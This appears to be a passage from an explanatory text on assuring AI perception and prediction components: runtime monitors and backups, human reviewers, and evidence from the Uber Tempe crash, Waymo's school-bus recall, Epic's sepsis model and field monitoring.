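Another safeguard rejects inputs that differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. They record how these properties vary in the training images and reject any new image with an extreme value for any of them. If each check rejects 1% of ordinary images and the properties are independent, the four together reject about 4%. A photograph of a child in an unusual pose may still pass all four checks, because its brightness and colours can be normal.

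Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether an image's unfamiliarity can predict that a detector will miss people in it. They ran YOLOv8, a standard object detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people, and it found 64.3% of the people at the chosen confidence threshold. They then added monitors that accept or reject each photograph. They set every monitor to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, and measured how many people the detector found in the accepted images. They also tested the monitors, with the same settings, on six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons, sketches and scenes with rain, snow or fog.

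| Monitor | Everyday photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of the six unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| GRAM: correlations between the detector's internal signals | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| KNN: distance to the nearest training images | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM: departure from the main patterns in training | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| KGFP: trained on the detector's failures | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

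Rejecting photographs at random would leave the share of people found at about 64.3%. The three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs (GRAM, KNN and ViM) did barely better on everyday photographs. This makes sense because a person half hidden by a parked car is a common sight but still hard to detect.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor, KGFP, on examples labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. KGFP compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, by converting each set into a list of 64 numbers and treating the two lists as directions. If the angle between them is too large, the monitor rejects the image.

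In the accepted everyday photographs, the share of people missed fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. The comparison of angles contributed little, because replacing it with an ordinary classifier only lowered the share of people detected from 84.5% to 83.7%. With a classifier that used only DINO, the share was 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining information from both networks and training on actual failures.

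The monitor achieved this by rejecting many of the hard images. The detector found about 6,930 people in the full test set. It found 84.5% of the people in accepted images, so even if all 6,930 were in those images, they contained at most about 8,200 people. The rejected images therefore contained at least 2,600 people, or 24% of the total. In a car, each rejection would require another way to check whether the road is clear.

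The monitor was much less useful in bad weather, where it cut the share of missed people by about 16%, compared with 57% on everyday photographs. Without the monitor, the detector did about equally well on both sets, so the difference comes from the monitor. The paper's conclusion gives KGFP's result as 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image as well, but the reported average for them is 34.2%.

KGFP still had the best average on unfamiliar images, but ViM did better on sketches, reaching 34.1% against KGFP's 29.5%. A system could use both types of monitor, although their false alarms would add up. Three monitors that each reject 5% of good inputs independently would together reject 14%.

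#### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors for unfamiliar inputs from monitors for signs that the model has failed. They argue that researchers should judge the second type against the model's actual errors. If a network classifies a snow-covered sign correctly, rejecting the image because it is unfamiliar reduces availability and prevents no error.

The researchers built one monitor of each type, in addition to the position check. The failure monitor records the range of the network's internal values for correct detections and raises an alarm when a new detection falls outside it. It can only examine detections, so it cannot catch an object the network missed. If a network reports no runway during a landing, the system can treat the missing detection as a failure, because there should be a runway in front of the aircraft. A car cannot do the same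 for pedestrians, since most images of a road contain none.

Dario and colleagues designed their test to include errors that the position check cannot detect. They used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, then added fog, blur, noise or changes in brightness at three strengths. This produced 33,180 altered images with the same recorded positions and angles as the originals. They also split the development data by runway, not by image.

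### Adding independent sensors and models

A second detector can find what the first one misses, but not when both fail on the same inputs. Suppose each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 0.01% of pedestrians. If the second detector instead misses 30% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the pair misses 0.3%, 30 times as many.

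The rule for combining the outputs also affects the error rates. If two detectors err independently, braking whenever either reports a pedestrian almost doubles the false alarms compared with a single detector. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but almost doubles the misses. Three independent detectors with a majority vote would miss the pedestrian in about 0.03% of encounters. But if heavy rain hides the pedestrian from all three in 0.2% of encounters, the system misses at least 0.2%, however accurate the detectors are in other conditions.

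Networks trained on the same photographs are likely to share some gaps, even if different teams designed them. Different sensors usually work better because they respond to different physical signals. For example, low sun can blind a camera but does not affect radar. But two sensors do not help if the same software error corrupts the data from both.

KGFP's monitor compares a pedestrian detector's values with those of DINO, a network trained differently. Zimmermann and colleagues expect the values to diverge when either network is outside its competence, which should make the monitor reject the image. On cartoons, however, the detector found only 19.3% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, so the two networks often appeared to agree when the detector had missed most of the people. Cartoons are an extreme test for a pedestrian detector, and KGFP is only one way to combine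 two networks, but the result shows that different training does not ensure that a monitor will detect a failure.

Engineers can test whether two detectors miss the same pedestrians. If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians, the first should miss about 100 in 10,000 encounters. If the second finds all 100, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 3% of the pedestrians the first one misses. The pair's miss rate is then at most about 0.03%, assuming the first detector's miss rate is known.

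This method becomes impractical when failures are rare. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, the team needs about 10 million encounters to collect 100 misses by one detector. If the detectors failed independently, both would miss the same pedestrian at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰. But even if the second detector caught all 100 pedestrians the first had missed, the data would only support an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the joint miss rate, which is 3,000 times higher. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that the independence of diverse systems cannot be validated. This calculation supports that view for very low failure rates. A team should therefore use the measured rate of joint failures in its safety calculations, not the product of the separate rates.

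### Monitoring the model and switching to a backup

Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a backup that is less capable but more dependable. It works as follows:

1. The model calculates its output from the current input.
2. The monitor examines the input, the output and the state of the system.
3. A decision module uses this information to choose between the model and the backup.
4. The system acts on the chosen output.
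5. When conditions return to normal, the decision module can give control back to the model.

The Department of Defense suggests four questions for the decision module. Was the current state of the system rare or absent during training? Is the input outside the range of the data used in development? Is the output outside the range observed during development? Would a very small change to the input change the output sharply? For a network that steers a car, the last question could be answered by running the network on several slightly altered copies of the same image. The rest of the system has to allow time for these extra runs.

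The backup can do less than the model. If a steering network becomes unreliable, for example, the backup might only keep the car in its lane while it slows to a stop. Engineers may be able to prove more about this limited controller than about the network, but they have to show that stopping is safe on that road.

#### What engineers must verify about the switch

A backup adds new ways for the system to fail. The Department of Defense lists six points to verify:

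- **Monitor:** It must identify in real time when the model is and is not dependable.
- **Switch:** Changing to the backup and back to the model must be timely, effective and reliable.
- **Backup:** It must perform adequately in the cases where the system uses it.
- **Interactions:** The parts must not cause harmful behaviour together.
- **People:** If a person is the backup, the plan must allow for attention, fatigue, response time and bias.
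- **Resources:** The whole arrangement must work with the available power and cooling.

A delay can undo the benefit of an accurate monitor, because the car keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem and the backup takes over. The change of control must also be smooth. If the network has turned the wheels to the left and the backup starts with them straight, the switch could make the car swerve.

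Switching back to the model too soon is another danger. If a monitor's score moved back and forth across its threshold in light fog, the car would alternate between the model and the backup several times a second. Engineers can prevent this by requiring, for example, three seconds without an alarm before the model regains control, but the car then spends more time on its less capable backup.

The backup takes over under unusual conditions, so a team needs to test it under those as well as ordinary ones. The team also needs to record which part was in control at every moment, or it may be unable to tell whether a crash came from the model, the monitor, the switch or the backup.

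#### How many errors remain

Four numbers determine how well the arrangement works. Let e be the model's error rate, r the share of its errors that the monitor catches, f the share of its correct outputs that cause a false alarm, and b the backup's error rate. The system's error rate is then

e(1 − r) + [er + (1 − e)f]b

The first term covers the errors the monitor misses. The expression in square brackets is the share of inputs that the system hands to the backup, and b is the share of those that the backup gets wrong.

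Suppose that the model errs on 1% of inputs, the monitor catches 90% of these errors and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the backup errs on 0.1% of the inputs it receives. The monitor misses errors on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of inputs. It hands over 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.85% of inputs to the backup, whose errors add about 0.006%. The whole system therefore errs on about 0.11% of inputs, roughly a ninth of the original rate. But only about 15% of the handovers involve a real error by the model.

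The calculation assumes that the backup's errors are independent of the model's errors and of the monitor's alarms, so b stays the same on the inputs the backup receives. This assumption is often optimistic because the backup tends to get the difficult cases. If the backup fails on 20% of the inputs that the model gets wrong, the system's error rate rises to 0.28%.

| Change from the example | System errors | Handovers | Handovers with a real error |
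|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Model's error rate falls to 0.5% | 0.06% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Monitor catches 99%, but false alarms rise to 30% | 0.04% | 31% | 3% |
| Backup fails on 20% of the model's errors | 0.28% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Backup fails on 10% of all handovers | 0.69% | 5.9% | 15% |

In the original example, almost all the remaining errors are ones the monitor misses, so a perfect backup would reduce the total only from 0.106% to 0.1%. Halving the model's error rate halves the number of missed errors without increasing handovers, which is a good reason to keep improving a model that has a monitor.

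The monitor also makes the system worse if the backup's error rate on handovers is higher than the share of handovers where the model was actually wrong, here about 15%. For a model that errs on 0.1% of inputs, this share falls to 1.8%. A backup that gets 5% of its cases wrong would therefore improve a system with the weaker model but harm one with the better model.

Dario and colleagues use three measures to separate these effects. Safety gain is the monitor's benefit, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the harm to the system's normal operation. When every input counts equally, these roughly correspond to er, e(1 − r) and (1 − e)f. Reporting only a monitor's accuracy hides the trade-off between them.

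The catch rate r is also hard to estimate because a good model makes few errors. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of errors, the monitor must catch all of 29 sampled errors. At an error rate of 1%, finding 29 errors takes about 2,900 independent inputs. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% takes about 30,000 inputs. The result may not hold under other conditions; for example, KGFP performed worse in bad weather.

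For a camera, the rates also have to apply to a whole encounter, because consecutive images tend to be wrong together. If the example's figures applied to single images and alarms were independent, a camera taking ten images a second would cause a handover about every 1.7 seconds. Grouping images would make handovers less frequent, but the team would have to measure all four rates again for the groups.

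### Having a person review the output

Designers often send uncertain cases to a person because a person can use knowledge that neither the model nor a simple backup has. For example, a doctor may know that a shadow on a scan comes from an old operation. But the person then becomes another part of the system, with an error rate that can change during a shift.

People need enough time to review an output. A radiologist may have several minutes to look at a scan, whereas a driver who has to prevent ghost braking may have less than a second. Calling the driver a safeguard would be misleading unless tests show that drivers can respond in time.

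The base rate of errors also makes reviews hard to evaluate. In the example above, a reviewer sees between five and six false alarms for every real error. Someone who approved every model output without looking would be right in 85% of reviews but miss every real error, so the system would fail as often as it would with no monitor. An approval rate or an average review score could therefore look good even when the review has no safety value.

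If the model improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy and the monitor stays the same, only about one handover in 56 contains an error, so the reviewer has even less reason to expect one. A team that improves its model should therefore check whether people still review the output carefully.

In the field experiment described in the section on hazard analysis, consultants did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities, which supports the concern about reliance. The result shows that capable people do not automatically correct a model's mistakes. The size of the effect may be different for people who approve safety alarms, because the consultants were using AI to produce work.

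A team can estimate the effect of fatigue in the same way as a backup's errors. If a rested reviewer gets 2% of handovers wrong and a tired one 10%, the system's error rate in the example would rise from 0.22% to 0.69% during the shift, even though the model and monitor stayed the same. These rates are invented, so a real team would have to measure its reviewers at different times of day and with a realistic number of cases.

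One way to measure how often reviewers miss errors is to place cases with known errors among the ordinary ones. If a reviewer approves 10 of 50 planted errors, the miss rate is 20%. The planted cases should be hard to recognise, and few enough that the reviewer doesn't start to expect an error in every second case. Reviewers may also pay more attention if they know they are being tested.

Reviewers can reduce over-reliance by recording their own judgement before they see the model's output, as Siddique advises for hazard analysis. This takes longer because they have to do the whole task, and it doesn't help if the case is ambiguous or the necessary information is missing. Some of the accidents in the next section involved human checks that failed in use.

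### Guarding the model or making it trustworthy

Engineers disagree about whether to concentrate on the parts around the model or on the model itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call these options "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and argue for safe use. In their view, engineers can assure ordinary software because they know exactly how it works. Engineers don't know this about a trained model, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating it as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs.

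Bloomfield and Rushby start from the system's purpose. They argue that engineers who know what a system is for can identify its hazards, decide how dependable each part has to be, and arrange the parts so that a single failure cannot cause an accident. They think that making the model itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and that attempts to do so usually provide little credible assurance. They would welcome better models but would not rely on them alone.

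Developers who work on the model can reasonably argue that improving it still matters, because a monitor never catches every error and its false alarms cause unnecessary handovers. In the calculation above, a better model reduced both the remaining errors and the number of handovers. Some systems also have no safe backup. If a robot must stop a patient's bleeding, doing nothing when the model is uncertain could be fatal.

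The most serious objection to guarding is that a guard may depend on the perception system it is supposed to check. For example, an emergency-braking system may use a simple, verified rule to stop before it reaches an object, but the rule gets the object's position from the perception system. If the perception system misses a person, the rule may not trigger the brakes.

In SMIRK, a simpler sensor could only partly protect against the neural network's errors. The radar tracks objects without a neural network, so a backup could brake for everything the radar detects on a collision course. This would prevent some of the network's misses from causing a crash. But the radar provides independent evidence only that something is there, not that it is a person, so the car would also brake for other objects. The network was supposed to prevent this ghost braking.

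Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for perception may need AI too. They recommend checkers that are different from the main system and "demonstrably more reliable". Engineers then have to establish the reliability of another trained model, which is much of the original problem. If they can build a more reliable pedestrian detector, they could use it as the main detector instead.

The guard can still be useful if its task is easier than the main perception system's. The main system may have to identify every road user and predict where each will go. The guard might only have to decide whether the next 20 metres are clear, and could stop the car whenever it is uncertain. It may therefore need fewer categories and less precise positions. Engineers would still have to measure how often the guard misses people in that area and whether the main system misses the same people.

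Other functions are easier to guard. A navigation system can compare the runway position reported by a camera with the aircraft's satellite position and an airport map. If they disagree, the pilot can abort the landing. No map shows where pedestrians will be, so the same method does not work for a car's pedestrian detector.

The outputs of language-model products also differ in how hard they are to check. An ordinary program can check whether a hospital timetable assigns a nurse to two places at once, even if a model needs considerable ability to produce the timetable. Checking whether a summary leaves out an important symptom is much harder, because the checker has to understand the patient's record. Bloomfield and Rushby expect these harder checks to use more AI.

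A guard is most justified where a simple check is possible, the system has a safe alternative, and the guard and the AI component rarely fail on the same inputs. In pedestrian detection, engineers can seldom show that all three conditions hold. They therefore need a more reliable detector as well as a guard, and evidence of how both behave on the same difficult inputs.

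## What accidents, recalls and field monitoring show

Engineers test for the failures they have thought of. Accidents, recalls and records of daily use can also reveal failures nobody anticipated, and show how the model, its safeguards and the people around it interact. This evidence is harder to interpret than test results because nobody controls the conditions and many cases go unrecorded.

### The Tempe crash

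On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and published the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

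| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
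| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time. At the first detection she was about 107 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 71 km/h. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and until the last 1.5 seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its assumed goal, which depended on its classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the assumed goal was normally to continue along that lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and often treated the woman as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would move along her lane, and neither prediction had her walking across the road.

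A correct label would have helped only partly. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk, because its designers had not allowed for jaywalking. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if the label stayed the same.

#### From a wrong label to a death

The model misclassified the woman and kept changing her label. Several design and management decisions allowed this error to lead to her death. The first was to discard her tracking history. Her successive positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane, however the software classified her.

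The second concerned emergency braking. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision required braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards, because braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash, the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

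Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. The car had about 22 metres left, and the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. If braking had begun at once under both limits, the impact speed would have been about 50 km/h, according to a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 metres per second cubed, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. With that value, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

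Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car also avoided the collision or slowed sharply.

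The operator was the last protection, but she looked down for about five of the final six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely watched the video recordings of the operator. The investigators treated her distraction as a typical effect of the over-reliance described earlier.

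#### What the earlier records could have shown

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally encountered people crossing the road between junctions, and their training covered this, so a hazard analysis should have included it.

Uber's crash records gave little warning of the fatal crash. Between September 2016 and that crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other. A manager who read only these records could have concluded that other drivers were the main problem. Searching the driving logs for people whose classification kept changing might have exposed the weakness without a crash.

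After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through newer software. Uber reported that this version recognised a pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. However, the developers already knew about the crash when they finished that software, so the simulation is good evidence that they fixed this case but weak evidence that the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

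### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children and had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended, which Texas law forbids. On October 17, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an evaluation because of media reports about a Waymo car in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

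The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own bus cameras. The district's drivers had not reported any Waymo violations, its assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 19 between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, the car drove past "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

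#### The fault and the update

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software version released on August 20, and widely used from mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After this change, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on. Testing whether the car recognises a school bus in images would not have revealed this, because the car had often recognised the bus and stopped.

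Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed an update on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On November 24, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on December 2 to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on December 10. No car had to go to a garage because all of them already had the update.

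Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin. At least one violation occurred in the first week of school in August, before the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault, on September 22. Some of the cars therefore passed buses for another reason, which this repair might not fix.

#### After the update

The school district complained that five violations had occurred after November 5, Government Technology reported. The violations are weak evidence against the software update, because all five occurred by November 14 and some cars did not receive the update until November 17.

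Later cases are stronger evidence. The district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another case on March 25. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

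Waymo responded that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

#### The remote assistant's answer

The NTSB is also investigating the Austin cases and describes one, from January 12, 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Another driver followed it, and nobody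 was hurt.

The assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB page is preliminary and the agency had not determined a probable cause. The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore goes too far. Investigators could also ask what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and why one wrong answer was enough to move a car that had correctly stopped. A more cautious design could keep the car waiting whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

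### Overall record and repeated failure

Waymo defends its cars mainly with their overall record. It says they are involved in 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It also believed that the November update had made them better than human drivers around school buses, and it refused to suspend service at school times. In its recall report, Waymo said that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Human drivers committed most of the thousands of illegal school-bus passes that Austin recorded in the same school year, according to School Bus Fleet.

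The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, replied in The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The safety researcher Phil Koopman also writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem.

An overall figure can hide a serious local weakness. Suppose that human drivers and driverless cars cover the same distance with these invented results.

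| Pedestrian injuries | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Near stopped school buses | 1 | 5 |
| Everywhere else | 119 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 10 |

A fleet of driverless cars could injure one-twelfth as many people as human drivers overall, but five times as many near school buses. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars have such a record, but the overall figure alone cannot rule it out.

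The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the 12 violations linked to the fault were independent, the lack of a collision would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a collision probability above about 22% per violation. A much lower probability would still be intolerable for a child crossing in front of a bus.

The large number of human violations also doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around stopped buses. If Austin had recorded 4,000 violations and Waymo's cars had committed 24 of them, or 0.6%, the cars would be safer only if they made up more than 0.6% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

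Pickford's comparison has limits too. A ticket can change one driver's behaviour, while a software update can change thousands of cars within days. But a fault also affects every car with the same software, and the cars repeat it until engineers find the cause. Repeated failures in a fleet are therefore better evidence of a continuing hazard than the same number of violations by unrelated drivers.

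Waymo's overall safety record is relevant to whether the service should exist. If Waymo's figure is right, replacing all its cars with human drivers would probably injure more pedestrians. The record also counts against the district's request, because people who could not take a driverless taxi at school times might travel with a human driver instead. But it does not justify leaving a known fault in place when a narrower restriction is available. Waymo could have made its cars avoid streets with school bus stops at those times, or wait until the stop arm had retracted, while keeping the rest of the service. It should have to show, using data from encounters with school buses, that its cars have become safe around them.

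### Evidence from hospitals and a school

#### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals can use a prediction model for years without knowing how well it works on their own patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model from the software company Epic that many US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

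| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

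This gap is a good reason for each hospital to check a model locally before relying on it. The study covers one hospital and a version of the model that Epic has since revised, so the miss rate it found may not apply to other hospitals or newer versions. The miss rate also doesn't measure harm to patients, because doctors often recognise sepsis without an alert.

#### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and reports 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The paper associates missing clinical validation with more recalls, which suggests that testing on patients before release could have found some of the problems earlier.

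The association does not prove that missing validation caused the recalls. Devices differ in how many hospitals use them and how closely their makers follow up, and a widely used device gives people more chances to notice a fault. The 890 devices with no recall are not necessarily safe. Some may have hardly any users, and a device that misses a tumour may leave no sign that it was wrong.

#### The snack bag in Baltimore County

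In October 2025, a gun detector that analyses camera images at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reportedly mistook a student's empty snack bag for a gun. Police officers arrived with their weapons drawn, handcuffed him and found no gun.

In a letter to families, the school's principal wrote that the district's security department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, reportedly unaware of the cancellation at the time, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police.

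On January 12 in Austin, the car had stopped correctly, but the reviewer's answer was wrong. In Baltimore, the detector produced a false positive and the reviewers made the right decision, but their decision did not reach the people who were about to act. A team that measured only how often reviewers judge an image correctly would count the Baltimore case as a success. It should also measure whether a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, and how long that takes. This matters for almost every alert from a gun detector, because guns in schools are so rare that most alerts will be false.

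### Monitoring a component in use

Field monitoring means collecting evidence about a component while people use it and deciding in advance what the team will do when that evidence gets worse.

#### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which the component failed, or almost failed, but nobody was harmed. Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so engineers who record them can find a dangerous pattern sooner. They first have to define which events count as near misses. For a pedestrian detector, they could record every case in which the car brakes very hard or comes within one second of a collision, or in which the detector changes a person's classification several times while tracking them.

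Any single reporting system can miss incidents. In Austin, the bus cameras recorded violations the drivers had not reported. Two independent systems can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose the cars' logs show 20 violations, bus cameras show 30, and 15 appear in both. The logs contain half of the violations the cameras found. If they also contain half of all violations, the total is about 20 × 30 / 15 = 40. Together the two systems found 35, so both missed about five. The true number is probably higher if both systems tend to miss the same cases, such as those at night.

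#### Late and missing labels

To count errors, a team has to know the right answers, which may arrive late or never. Suppose a hospital model handles 100 patients a day and doctors establish each patient's correct diagnosis 30 days later. If the model suddenly deteriorates, it will process about 3,000 patients before the team can confirm any of the resulting errors.

Missing labels can also make a poor model look perfect. Imagine a model that selects 100 of 1,000 patients for a follow-up scan. The scans find 20 cases of a disease, while another 30 patients have the disease but never get a scan. The hospital's records contain only the 20 cases the model caught, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is actually 40%. If the hospital also scanned a random tenth of the other 900 patients, it would expect to find three cases and could estimate that the model had missed about 30. It would have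 to weigh this information against the cost and risk of the extra scans.

A warning that prevents harm can look like a false alarm, for example when early treatment keeps a patient well or a monitor makes a car brake in time to avoid a collision.

#### Drift alarms

While a team waits for labels, it can watch for drift, a gradual change in a component's inputs, outputs or error rate. Some signs are available immediately but hard to interpret.

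| Signal | When it is available | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of images taken at night | At once | New conditions or a faulty sensor |
| Outputs, such as alerts per 100 patients | At once | More real cases or more false alarms |
| Disagreement with another sensor or a person | Within seconds to hours | An error by either one |
| Confirmed errors | Days to months later, if ever | A real change in performance |

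Drift alarms are most useful as a reason to check a fresh, labelled sample, because inputs can change without the model becoming less accurate. Sepsis alerts, for example, might double during an influenza outbreak because twice as many patients are seriously ill. A model can also fail without any visible drift. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software change, and a monitor that checked only whether the streets looked the same as before would have missed it.

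#### Triggers for restriction and withdrawal

Setting the triggers before release matters because the team will later be under pressure to keep the system running. Suppose the highest tolerable rate is one illegal pass of a stopped school bus per 100,000 encounters, and the fleet has 10,000 encounters a month. At that rate, the team would expect 0.1 violations a month, and the probability of at least one in a month is about 10%. Restricting the fleet after every violation would therefore cause roughly one unnecessary restriction a year. The probability of two or more in a month is only about 0.5%, so a reasonable rule would be to investigate after one violation and restrict the fleet after two in a month. For a failure that is very likely to kill someone, a single event should be enough to restrict the fleet.

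Waymo had to make such decisions about a different problem when its cars drove into motorway construction zones. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into these zones on April 11 and 19, 2026. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day, decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began installing an update on June 16. It started returning cars to motorways on June 25.

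Waymo restricted the cars in the conditions where they had failed and kept the rest of the service running. But it did not restrict them at school times in Austin, although the school district had asked it to. The May events show that ending a restriction after a first repair can be premature. A safer rule would require tests in construction zones that differ from those in the original incidents, then a gradual return to service there with closer monitoring.

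### The limits of field data

To calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents, you need to know how often the situation occurred. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a month with few violations reflects a successful software update or fewer encounters with buses. If the cars had illegally passed one in 1,000 stopped school buses before the update, they would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. To show a tenfold reduction, they would need about 30,000 such encounters.

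Total distance is a poor substitute for this number. A million kilometres on motorways may include no stopped school buses, while a few thousand kilometres near schools could include hundreds. Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness if the humans drive on different roads, at different times or in worse weather.

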